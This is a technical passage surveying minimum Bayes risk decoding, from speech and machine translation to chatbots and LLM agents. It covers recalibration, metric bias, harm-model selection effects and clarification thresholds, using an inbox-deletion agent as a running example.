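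In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report two numbers at every step. For request uncertainty, the agent rates how much the user has left unspecified. For action confidence, it rates whether its next action will help, given its current understanding. The agent asks for clarification when request uncertainty reaches 0.5. Matsnev made half of the test tasks incomplete, for example by removing the colour from a shopping request or the object from a household instruction.

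Averaged over five models, this method detected incomplete requests better than prompts that asked for a single confidence figure. Its F-measure, which here balances needless questions against missed requests, was about 0.2 to 0.3 higher. Results varied widely between models. On shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the incomplete requests, and GPT-5.1 on only 11%. Average task success over all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with this method. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task.

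Request uncertainty can't be used directly to calculate expected loss because it isn't a probability. In Matsnev's prompt, 0.5 means that at least one detail is open and the user probably has a preference about it. It doesn't give the possible readings or their probabilities. Action confidence looks more like a probability, but with GPT-5.1 the confidence was always too high, with a calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. Even when confidence figures rank successful runs above failed ones, the ranking can mislead. On the household tasks, Matsnev replaced the figures with random numbers and combined them over each run in the same way. The random numbers separated successes from failures about as well as the real figures, because failed runs took more steps.

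### A measured risk that lost to a simple assumption

Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, tried to measure misunderstanding directly. They tested five language models on messages sent by another model. Before a model acted on a message, they asked it in separate calls which task the message described. The options were the intended task, a similar one and "none of these". For "Who designed this building?", for example, the intended task is to name a person, and a model that gives a profession has answered a different question. They measured risk as the share of wrong choices.

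The measured errors reflected the order of the list as well as misunderstanding. One model, Nemotron, chose wrongly in 24% of cases when the intended task was last on the list but in only 3% to 5% when it was first or second. An agent that uses a model to choose among interpretations should therefore shuffle them several times and average the results.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the risk predicted what models did. In a controlled set of 480 cases, a model had to choose an operation on a table, such as returning a value or the name of its field. They scored the measured risk by its average squared distance from the outcome (the Brier score), where the outcome was 1 if the model did the similar task and 0 if it did the intended one. The risk scored 0.013 worse than assuming the model would always do the intended task, with a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.017.

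The signal can still be useful. Always predicting zero scores well when failures are rare, but it doesn't help an agent decide which message to check, and the Brier score ignores how much harm a failure would do. In a separate question-answering test of four models, measured risk averaged 12.7% for responses that followed the wrong task and 3.4% for the rest. But measured risk seems to be on the wrong scale. For the same question and model, a rise of 10 percentage points in measured risk went with only 0.77 points more wrong-task responses, so an agent that used the raw figure in its expected loss would greatly exaggerate the difference between two wordings.

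### Recalibration and its limits

Recalibration corrects the scale of a score by comparing past scores with outcomes. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes two standard methods. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant, much as developers of speech recognizers divided acoustic scores by 12. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, σ(az + b), where z is the raw score and a and b come from the data. Williams and Balakrishnan used Platt scaling to turn the outputs of their support vector machines into probabilities. A third method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that can have any shape as long as it never falls as the score rises.

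With two readings, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. A reported 0.97 has odds of about 32 to 1, which become about 5.7 to 1, or 0.85. This is exactly the correction the overconfident inbox agent needs. To delete without asking, it would need a corrected probability of 0.96, which requires a raw score above 0.998. If the data include requests whose true reading was missing from the list, the correction also accounts for the average omitted probability. But these methods do not change the order of the scores, so they cannot help if the model scores its wrong readings as high as its right ones.

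The correction may also fail on new kinds of request. A common way to adapt it is to give more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work. A given case must be as likely to be right in the new setting as in the old, and the old data must include cases like the new ones. Both conditions could fail if the correction was learned from requests to tidy newsletters and the user asks the agent to tidy a shared legal archive.

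Experiments support the concern. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling left Mistral-7B's most confident predictions too confident on unfamiliar data, and this is the range in which an agent decides to delete. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models to be better calibrated and combined their stated confidence with agreement among samples. The calibration error fell from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones, which was still higher than the original error on familiar ones. Recalibration can even make the error worse. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the main method cut the error from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language changed, but a variant did worse than uncorrected token probabilities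 when researchers moved it between sets of mathematics problems.

Averaging several models is a partial remedy. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) point out that MBR assumes the model's distribution is a good substitute for the true one. They averaged the expected loss over several versions of a model and found the result useful both for choosing an output and for deciding when to give none. The method needs only samples, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable. It helps most when the models' outputs differ, and it would not correct an assumption about an instruction that all the models share. Conformal prediction addresses coverage directly by making a list long enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, but it also relies on past cases that resemble the new ones.

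Rare, severe cases are harder still, because an average can hide them. Suppose an agent reports 0.97 confidence on each of 1,000 requests to delete mail. It is right on 885 of 900 routine requests and 85 of 100 that involve irreplaceable mail, or 970 in all, so its calibration looks perfect. But if wrongly deleting irreplaceable mail has a loss of 1,000, each of those 100 deletions has an expected loss of 150.

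Checking the severe cases separately takes a lot of data. Even for routine mail, measuring an accuracy of 97% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 requests with known outcomes. For mail with a loss of 1,000, the deletion threshold is 99.6%. A developer would need about 750 such requests without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that an agent's deletions meet that threshold.

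## Machine translation: what happens when the loss is an imperfect metric

Accurate probabilities help only if the loss measures what matters to the user. Counting word errors works well for speech recognition because a recording has one correct transcript. A sentence can have many good translations, and a good one may share few words with the translation a human wrote. Developers therefore rely on automatic metrics that approximate human judgement. MBR selects the translation that scores best on the chosen metric, even if the metric overrates it. An agent has the same problem if its estimates of harm come from a learned model.

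### Each loss mainly improves its own score

Kumar and Byrne applied MBR to Chinese news stories. Their translation system produced 1,000 English candidates for each sentence, and MBR chose among them using one of four losses. The first is based on BLEU, which rewards matching words and phrases and penalizes translations that are too short. The second is word error, the edit distance used in speech recognition, and the third is a variant that ignores word order. The fourth uses parse trees to compare grammatical structure. For each part of the Chinese sentence, it finds the corresponding parts of two English translations and counts a mismatch if they differ.

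The word-based losses can miss grammatical differences between translations. In one candidate, Guangdong "exported high-tech products", while another has only "guangdong 's high-tech products", without a verb. The two had identical BLEU scores and word error rates, but their parse-tree error rates were 65% and 92%, respectively.

The table shows how each loss performed on every metric. Higher is better for BLEU and lower is better for the rest.

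| Loss used to choose | BLEU | Word error | Word error, any order | Parse-tree error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MAP) | 31.2 | 64.9 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| BLEU | 31.5 | 65.1 | 41.1 | 68.9 |
| Word error | 31.3 | 64.3 | 40.8 | 68.5 |
| Word error, any order | 31.3 | 64.6 | 40.4 | 68.6 |
| Parse tree | 30.7 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 68.0 |

Three of the four losses gave the best result on their own metric. The exception was word error, where the parse-tree loss did slightly better. But the parse-tree loss also scored 0.5 BLEU points lower than MAP. The gains are small. On word error, the matching loss gained 0.6 points, which is less than the 0.9-point margin of even a lenient 70% confidence interval. Kumar and Byrne had not yet checked whether the parse-tree loss agreed with human judgement.

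### More evidence matters more than more choices

As in speech recognition, researchers moved from lists to lattices. In *Lattice Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, Tromble, Kumar and colleagues (2008) replaced BLEU with an approximation that is a sum over short runs of words, which made the calculation feasible on a lattice. They then separately varied the set of translations MBR could choose from and the set over which it averaged the loss. The table gives BLEU scores.

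| Choose from | Average over | Arabic to English | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-best list | 1,000-best list | 44.2 | 28.1 | 42.2 |
| Lattice | 1,000-best list | 44.1 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| 1,000-best list | Lattice | 44.6 | 28.5 | 42.6 |
| Lattice | Lattice | 44.9 | 28.5 | 42.6 |

The MAP scores were 43.7, 27.9 and 41.4. Almost all the benefit of the lattice came from averaging over more translations rather than from having more to choose from. This is encouraging for agents, which may have only a few sensible actions but many things the user could have meant.

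Comparing 1,000 candidates with one another takes a million comparisons. DeNero, Chiang and Knight (2009), in *Fast Consensus Decoding over Translation Forests*, avoided this by computing the average count of each word and short phrase across all the candidates, then comparing each candidate with those averages. On 1,000-best lists this gave the same small gains as MBR and ran 80 times faster on average. They also applied it to forests, which resemble lattices but store grammatical structure. BLEU rose by 1.0 point on one system and by 0.1 to 0.4 on the other three. In one case the method recovered Ariel Sharon's remark that the Palestinians were hesitant, which the most probable translation had left out while keeping his readiness to resume talks with them.

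The shortcut is equivalent to MBR only when the similarity score is a weighted sum of the counts. An agent should be wary of it, because harm is rarely a weighted sum. If a user is equally likely to want none or all of ten files deleted, the average is five deletions, which is wrong in both cases.

When translations from several systems are pooled, their scores may not be comparable. If one system scores its two candidates 7 and 3, and another scores its own 90 and 10, we can't tell from the scores which of the four is most probable. *Generalized Minimum Bayes Risk System Combination* (Duh, Sudoh and colleagues, 2011) notes that developers usually gave every candidate the same probability, so a bad translation could be chosen just because many others resembled it. Duh and colleagues kept the equal probabilities but split the loss into 14 components and tuned their weights on 500 sentences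 with known translations. On English-to-Japanese patents, the best of three systems scored 35.87 BLEU, ordinary minimum Bayes risk (MBR) over all three scored 35.45, and the tuned version scored 36.65.

The tuned weights both measure quality and compensate for the missing probabilities. A developer who tuned an agent's losses this way might get better decisions, but could no longer treat the losses as measures of how bad each mistake is.

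### Why neural translation revived the method

Neural translation systems mostly used beam search to look for the most probable output, an approach called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Researchers then noticed that more thorough searches often produced worse translations, and that the most probable output was often an empty string. Eikema and Aziz argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the MAP rule is at least partly responsible for these failures, and that the models may be sound.

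They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On text like the training data, the samples covered between 16% and 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. On separate test data, they covered 7% to 9% for German and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. The models spread probability so thinly that the single most probable translation revealed little about the rest. The beam search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the German test sentences, and for only 5% to 8% of the Nepali and Sinhala ones. The empty string was also rare, appearing about once in 1,000 samples when it appeared at all.

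The samples also matched human translations better than beam search did in length and word frequency. Single samples were still poor translations, averaging 22.4 on the test data on METEOR, another metric based on matching words, against 28.6 for beam search. MBR with 30 samples scored 28.8. It beat beam search for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3) but lost for German (34.4 against 37.1). The comparison favoured MBR because METEOR was both the utility it used and the test metric, so its small overall lead is weak evidence of better translations.

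The reason to use MBR here differs from the reason to use it in agents. For many of these sentences, no translation had close to half the probability, so MBR could choose a different translation from MAP. But once an agent has grouped its samples into a few readings of "clean up my inbox", one reading may well have 70% or 97% of the probability. The agent uses MBR mainly because some mistakes are much worse than others, not because the probability is thinly spread.

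### Neural metrics and human ratings

Metrics based on matching words penalize good translations that use different words. For example, a German news report said that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage". Beam search translated this literally as "with announcement", while human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue". *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested MBR with BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, and with YiSi, which uses a neural network to compare word meanings but is not trained on ratings.

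They used 1,000 samples per sentence and hired professional translators to mark the errors. A major error counted as 5, most minor errors as 1 and minor punctuation errors as 0.1. The results for English to German were:

| Translation | Human error score | BLEURT v0.2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 0.39 | 75.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam search | 2.03 | 71.6 | 34.3 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 | 70.5 | 34.7 |
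| MBR with YiSi | 2.45 | 71.6 | 34.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 1.57 | 77.1 | 29.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 1.66 | 79.0 | 25.4 |

Both versions of BLEURT produced significantly better translations than beam search, although BLEU scores fell sharply. From German to English, where there were few errors to begin with, BLEURT v0.2 reduced the error score from 0.345 to 0.272.

In the same table, MBR with BLEURT v0.2 scored 3.4 points higher than the human translator on BLEURT, but human raters gave it an error score more than four times as high. BLEURT is useful for telling poor translations from better ones, but its scores are too high for the translations that MBR uses it to select.

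### Better scores without better translations

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found that MBR reproduces the biases of its metric. One metric they used, chrF, counts matching runs of characters and can be set to favour precision or recall. Precision is the share of the candidate that appears in the reference translation, and recall is the share of the reference that appears in the candidate. From Danish to Esperanto, human translations averaged 11.9 tokens, while MBR translations averaged 12.5 when chrF favoured recall and 10.6 when it favoured precision. No metric they used as the utility gave the best results on all the other metrics.

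In the same experiments, bad training data affected MBR less than beam search. When about 10% of the training examples had a copy of the source sentence in place of the translation, beam search copied the source around half the time and MBR less than 10% of the time. A copy scores badly under MBR because it resembles few of the other samples. This protection works only while the error is uncommon among the samples.

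Researchers had often assumed that they could avoid metric bias by evaluating with a different metric. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, using 128 samples per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro in 14 language pairs. Their baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step. Using the neural metric MetricX as the utility lowered the MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66. The score on XCOMET-XXL, another neural metric, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, but BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1.

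Human raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs and did not see the improvement that the neural metrics showed. MBR with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and MBR with MetricX made Chinese-to-English translations significantly worse. The table shows the human error scores for two language pairs by type of text. The last column is for a method that combines several metrics.

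| Text | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | MBR with combined metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.16 |
| English to German, reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.81 |
| English to German, Mastodon posts | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| English to German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| Chinese to English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Chinese to English, reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
| Chinese to English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.58 |

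In the Chinese reviews, MBR with MetricX lowered the score for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the score for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one passage, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it has not but can go out in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. That translation reads smoothly, and both metrics scored it above the greedy translation, which had no accuracy errors.

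Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR used to help mainly by making translations more fluent. Modern language models already write fluently, so MBR has less to improve and the loss of accuracy is more visible. That would explain why the earlier BLEURT experiments had better results. MetricX also compares a candidate only with the other samples, not with the source sentence, so an invented detail that many samples share can raise a candidate's score.

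### Combining metrics

The combined method in the table ranks the 128 samples on each metric separately and selects the one with the best average rank. Human raters preferred it to greedy decoding overall (p < 0.001), and it was the best system in five of the six language pairs. The method works because the metrics have different flaws. For example, CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 both gave the out-of-stock translation a low score, which outweighed the high scores from MetricX and XCOMET-XXL.

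Combining metrics reduced the bias without making the scores reliable. Kovacs and colleagues measured agreement with the raters using Kendall's tau, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. For Chinese-to-English translation, tau was 0.289 for MetricX and 0.348 for an average of three metrics from the COMET family. For English-to-German, the values were only 0.089 and 0.140. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human ratings, since only one rater judged each translation.

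### What more samples can and cannot fix

Jinnai cites *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara et al., 2025), which shows that, under mild assumptions, the expected utility of the output MBR selects approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. Halving the remaining gap therefore takes about four times as many samples.

That rate is slow for an agent facing rare, severe losses. In the inbox example with a 3% chance that deletion is wrong, deleting has an expected loss of 3 and asking has a loss of 4. If the agent estimates the 3% by sampling, the standard error of the loss from deleting is about 17/√N. With 50 samples it is 2.4, more than twice the gap between the two actions. Reducing it to 0.5 takes roughly 1,200 samples.

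More samples reduce only sampling error, so they cannot correct a bias that the model's outputs share. If a metric scores "out of stock" above "not yet shipped", a larger sample could make the wrong choice more consistent. The guarantee does not show that the model's probabilities are right or that the metric measures what people care about.

The computation grows faster than the number of samples. If generating a candidate takes G units of computation and comparing two takes U, then N candidates take about GN + UN². With 128 samples, every sentence needs 16,384 comparisons, and each may require running a large neural network. Jinnai notes that faster algorithms reduce the second term to about UN log N, which is still much more computation than beam search needs. Kovacs and colleagues also tested a less demanding method that scores each candidate once, keeps the best 32 and applies MBR to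 those.

An agent with four actions and 50 sampled readings needs 200 loss estimates, but only 12 if the readings fall into three groups.

### Swapping the sentences is not the same as unequal harm

Many translation metrics are asymmetric, meaning that the score can change when the candidate translation and the reference swap roles. If the candidate is "delete branches" and the reference is "delete the old local branches", word precision is 100%, because every word of the candidate appears in the reference. If the two swap roles, precision is 40%. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, point out that BLEU and COMET are both asymmetric in this way, and that ordinary MBR uses only one direction. They split the MBR score into four parts, two of which measure the match, one in each direction, and give each part an adjustable weight. In one test,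 weights tuned on 2022 data raised the chrF score on 2023 data only slightly, from 50.05 to 50.18.

This asymmetry comes from how the metric counts matches and does not reflect harm, so a developer may reasonably want to remove it. Müller and Sennrich tried this by taking the harmonic mean of the scores in the two directions, but the translations were still too short.

Doing the same to an agent's losses would be a serious mistake. In the inbox example, deleting mail that the user wanted to archive has a loss of 100, and archiving mail that the user wanted to delete has a loss of 5. If the agent used the harmonic mean of the two, about 9.5, for both mistakes, it would delete without asking once it was 58% sure. With the original losses, it would do so only once it was 96% sure.

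### When a learned model estimates the harm

An agent may get its losses from a learned model, such as a language model that rates how harmful each action would be under each reading. If the agent picks the action with the lowest estimated loss, it tends to pick one whose harm the model underestimates. Suppose 128 plans all have a true expected loss of 20, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest estimate will average about 7. If asking the user has a loss of 10, the agent will usually act when it should have asked. With only four plans, the lowest estimate averages about 15, so the agent will usually ask.

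A short list of actions that developers have checked is therefore safer than a large set of generated plans. The lattice experiments suggest that the agent would lose little by using the short list, since the gain in those experiments came from considering more possible meanings, not from having more options.

A harm model could also have a bias similar to the preference for fluent translations. It might rate a plan described as "tidying up unused files" as safer than one described as "permanently deleting 400 files", even if the commands are identical. Scoring the commands and the files they would change would reduce that risk.

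Averaging ranks, the remedy that worked best in translation, is poorly suited to choosing agent actions because it ignores how large each harm is. Suppose an agent has four possible actions and five harm models. Four of the models give deleting a loss of 3, asking a loss of 4, and the other two actions higher losses. The fifth gives asking the lowest loss, 4, and deleting the highest, 100. If the best rank is 0, deleting has an average rank of 0.6 and asking 0.8, so the agent deletes. The average loss is 22.4 for deleting and 4 for asking, so an agent that averages losses asks. Averaging losses takes the fifth model's large loss into account, but it requires all the models to use the same scale. It also helps only if the models make different mistakes, which is less likely if they learned from the same human ratings.

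Developers also need to test the harm model on the actions the agent actually selects. A model that is accurate on a random set of actions may still be wrong about the selected ones, because selection favours actions whose harm it underestimates. Checking with a second learned model is not enough. Selecting translations with MetricX improved their XCOMET-XXL scores, but human raters did not find an improvement. Kovacs and colleagues suggest collecting human ratings of MBR's own outputs and training a new metric on them, but warn that this is expensive and that the new metric might not work for other systems. The equivalent for an agent would be to have people review a sample of its selected actions, including those it rated as harmless, and repeat the review whenever the agent or the harm model changes.

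## Chatbots: choosing the answer closest to the other samples

Translation metrics cannot measure whether a chatbot's advice is good, so researchers use a language model as a judge instead. Judges are more reliable when they compare an answer with one that a person wrote, but a chatbot in use has no such reference. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses the chatbot's other samples as references. The judge scores each sampled answer against all the others, and MBR selects the answer with the highest average score.

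### What a judge adds

Wu and colleagues tested five Llama chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and drew 30 answers to each prompt. The judge was Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained to grade answers from 1 to 5. They compared MBR with greedy decoding and with best-of-N, in which the judge grades each answer on its own and the answer with the highest grade is chosen.

GPT-4o graded the answers on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and measures how often the grader prefers a model's answer to one from GPT-4, with a correction for length. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, which the grader scores from 1 to 10. The table shows the change from greedy decoding, averaged over the five models. ROUGE counts shared words, and BERTScore uses a neural network to compare words in context.

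| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with the judge | +1.7 points | +0.13 |
| MBR with ROUGE | +1.3 points | +0.11 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.5 points | +0.08 |
| MBR with embeddings of whole answers | −1.4 points | +0.03 |
| MBR with the judge | +3.6 points | +0.28 |

With MBR and the judge, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 won 23.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter version did with greedy decoding (22.8%). The benefit levelled off at around 20 samples and was larger for writing than for mathematics or logic puzzles. GPT-4o and Prometheus may share some biases, as neural translation metrics do, but Wu and colleagues report that a human study supported GPT-4o's grades.

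MBR also beat best-of-N on MT-Bench with all six judges tested. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, MBR gained 0.41 and best-of-N gained 0.06. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges may grade better when they can compare an answer with something, or that averaging many grades may cancel some of the judge's mistakes. They did not separate the two explanations. If the comparison helps, an agent could benefit too, because a judge can probably rate the harm of deleting mail more accurately when the prompt specifies what the user wanted.

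### Training the gain into the model

Comparing 30 answers with one another takes almost 900 judgements per prompt. To avoid this computation, Wu and colleagues trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the models' own MBR results. Each model wrote 12 answers to each of 3,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair. The researchers then updated the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer of a pair more probable relative to the worse one. They repeated the process twice with new prompts.

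Training raised the larger model's AlpacaEval win rate with a single greedy answer from 8.2% to 15.3%, above the 13.6% it had reached with MBR before training. The smaller model rose from 5.2% to 8.9%, slightly below its earlier 10.0% with MBR. Training on pairs chosen by best-of-N helped less, giving 12.8% for the larger model and 6.4% for the smaller one. When the smaller model learned only to imitate the highest-scoring answers, it reached just 6.5%, so the contrast with bad answers seems to matter.

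A developer who trained an agent this way would give up some control, because the loss becomes part of the model. If a company decided that a wrong deletion was ten times as bad as it had thought, it would have to retrain the model instead of changing one number in a loss table.

### How a vague answer wins

When an instruction is ambiguous, choosing the answer most similar to the other samples can wrongly favor a vague answer. Suppose that three of five sampled answers follow reading A and two follow reading B. Two of these answers have a similarity of 1 if they follow the same reading and 0 otherwise, so on average an A answer scores 0.6 and a B answer scores 0.4. A vague answer that touches on both readings, with a similarity of 0.65 to all five, scores 0.65 and wins. If the vague answer is added as a sixth sample, it wins by more because it also matches itself. It then averages 0.71,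 and an A answer averages 0.61.

This can happen only because the similarity measure violates the triangle inequality. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the vague answer is 0.35 from each reading, so the path from A to B through it is 0.70, shorter than the direct distance of 1. If the triangle inequality held, an answer equally far from both readings would be at least 0.5 from each. It would score at most 0.5 against the original five samples and lose to A. A compromise could then win only if no reading had more than half of the samples. Neural similarity scores and judges' grades don't have to satisfy the triangle inequality, so a compromise can win under them even when one reading has a majority.

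*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives an example from customer service. A customer's router keeps losing its connection, and the prompt tells the model to write either a list of repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. The samples include two lists, three emails and one answer that gives a few steps and then a line to send to the shop. MBR with BLEURT, the neural metric from the translation experiments, selects the mixed answer.

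The mixed answer breaks the instruction, but a customer could still use the relevant half and ignore the other. In other conversations, an answer that covers both readings may be the most helpful one. An agent that acted on both halves would reset the router and also claim a replacement for a router that might now work, and the customer could not ignore an unwanted action that the agent had already taken.

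A judge may add to the problem by preferring cautious wording. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines pairs of answers about images, rated by GPT-4V. Where the two answers were of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "likely" or "suggests", as the rejected ones. A text judge with the same preference would favour answers that avoid committing to one reading.

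### Similarity scores that keep groups apart

Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of answers with known groups to measure how often other groups distort the choice. The answers were grouped by conversational purpose (such as asking or informing) in a third of the sets, by emotion in another third, and by format (such as a list or a paragraph) in the rest. A language model wrote 25 answers for each group, or 350,000 in all. Eikema and colleagues then checked whether the answer MBR chose from the whole set was also the one it would have chosen from that answer's group alone.

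It was in only 36.3% of sets with BERTScore and 48.3% with BLEURT. These figures show that answers from other groups often change which member of a group wins. They don't measure how often MBR picks a mixed answer, because the model wrote each answer for a single group.

Eikema and colleagues tried three ways to reduce this influence:

- A cut-off counts any similarity below a threshold as zero or a small constant. With a threshold of 0.7, the vague answer in the example with readings A and B would score close to zero and A would win.
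- Clustering sorts the answers into groups and applies MBR only within the largest.
- Structure embeddings multiply each similarity by a second score, from a model trained to recognize the groups, for how alike the two answers are in structure.

The cut-off raised the share of matching choices by about 12 percentage points with BERTScore and 6 with BLEURT. Clustering raised it by 37 and 28 points, and structure embeddings by 39 and 29. The last two methods had an advantage because they used a model trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of group.

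Results on ordinary prompts were less consistent. Eikema and colleagues drew 30 answers per prompt from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They then used Prometheus to compare the chosen answers with answers from an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval and from GPT-4o on MT-Bench. The table gives win rates.

| Benchmark | Ordinary MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
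| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The largest gain, 13.7 points, amounts to 11 of MT-Bench's 80 questions, and the same method did slightly worse than ordinary MBR on the other two tests. Eikema and colleagues also checked whether the gains were larger on prompts whose answers varied more in structure. They found no clear trend, so the improvement may have another cause.

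Clustering keeps an agent from compromising between readings, but it brings back the problem with the MAP rule, because the agent chooses the reading with the most samples. The agent then uses MBR only to choose how to carry out that reading.

### Combining samples into a new answer

Tomov and colleagues do the opposite and deliberately combine the samples, for example by keeping every item that appears in at least half of them. They drew 20 samples per question from four models. On questions with several correct answers, the combined answer from the smallest Gemma model wrongly included or left out an average of 0.729 items per question, compared with 0.838 for the best single sample under the same loss. The other three models improved by less. On F1, another name for the F-measure, all four models gained less than 0.01.

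They applied the same rule to summaries, treating each as a network of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". A separate metric that checks a summary against its source rose by about 0.02 for each model. The gains were generally largest when the samples disagreed.

The combined structure can be hard to turn back into text. For translations, Tomov and colleagues averaged numerical representations of the samples' meanings. No sentence corresponds exactly to the average, so they used the nearest sample when they needed text. Under their distance measure, the nearest sample is the one ordinary MBR would have chosen, so averaging loses its advantage.

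This method suits an agent when it can decide each item separately. If a user asks the agent to invite "the design team" to a meeting, for example, each sample may list slightly different people. A missing or unwanted invitation does about the same harm whoever else is on the list, so the agent can apply a probability threshold to each person, as it can when choosing which branches to delete. If the samples have little in common, the combined set may be empty. Tomov and colleagues regard an empty set as the model declining to answer, and for an agent it would usually mean doing nothing.

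Combining steps from different plans is dangerous when the steps depend on one another. Suppose a user asks an agent to move old reports off a laptop, and three sampled plans each copy the reports to a different server and then delete the originals. An agent that kept only the steps found in at least half of the plans would delete the reports without copying them anywhere, although every sampled plan was safe. This happens because the loss counts wrong steps one at a time, even though deleting is safe only after copying. The agent should calculate the loss for whole plans, or treat "copy, then delete" as a single item.

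### The most typical answer and the least harmful action

Methods that look for agreement assume that the typical answer is likely to be right. In *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026) state the assumption that true answers cluster while invented ones scatter. At Meta, they used MBR to draft interpretations of regulations from 16 samples by four models, and experts still approve every interpretation. In a blind review, legal experts preferred the system's draft to a human one in 30 of 37 comparisons. Part of this advantage came from the test format, because reviewers saw isolated passages and marked down human drafts for not defining terms that were defined elsewhere.

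The system gives no answer if the best average similarity is below 0.8. In the example with readings A and B, that rule would reject both the A answer and the vague one, so it can detect some ambiguity. But the rule depends on the models making different mistakes. In an illustration with four models, four samples each and a 10% error rate, Fang and colleagues put the chance of a false consensus at about 1 in 100 million if errors are independent. The chance rises to about 1 in 10,000 if samples from the same model have a correlation of 0.5. The assumption is even less likely to hold for ambiguous instructions, because models often share a default interpretation and a user who wants something unusual has not made a mistake.

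Agreement among samples can add little to an agent's success rate. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had a web agent choose each action by majority vote, which *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) describes as MBR with exact matching. Going from one sample to 20 raised the agent's success rate from 38.8% to 43.0% on one benchmark but lowered it from 22.6% to 15.1% on a second benchmark with longer tasks. The researchers suspect that equivalent actions with different wording split the vote.

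Agreement between runs may be more useful for deciding whether to answer at all. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four agents repeatedly on 200 research questions. A vote over three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed improved accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the agents, but they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Requiring three runs to agree would be too weak a safeguard for deleting mail, because if each run independently chooses deletion with probability 0.70, all three choose it 34% of the time.

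None of these scores measures harm, and a better similarity measure would not either. In the inbox example, archiving had the lowest expected loss even when there was a 70% probability that the user meant deletion. To account for harm, the agent has to score each action against what the user may have meant rather than against its other plans.

*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) applies a rule of this form to tutoring. The program scores each of 32 sampled replies to a student under several possible teaching strategies and weights the scores by the strategies' probabilities. This raised the average reward from a separate grading model to 0.892, from 0.858 with ordinary sampling. Under a worst-case rule, which counted only the lowest score among the plausible strategies, the average was 0.809. The plausible strategies often included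 weak ones, such as giving a generic reply, and the rule optimized for them. A cautious rule can therefore also produce vague answers if the strategies it considers include poor ones.

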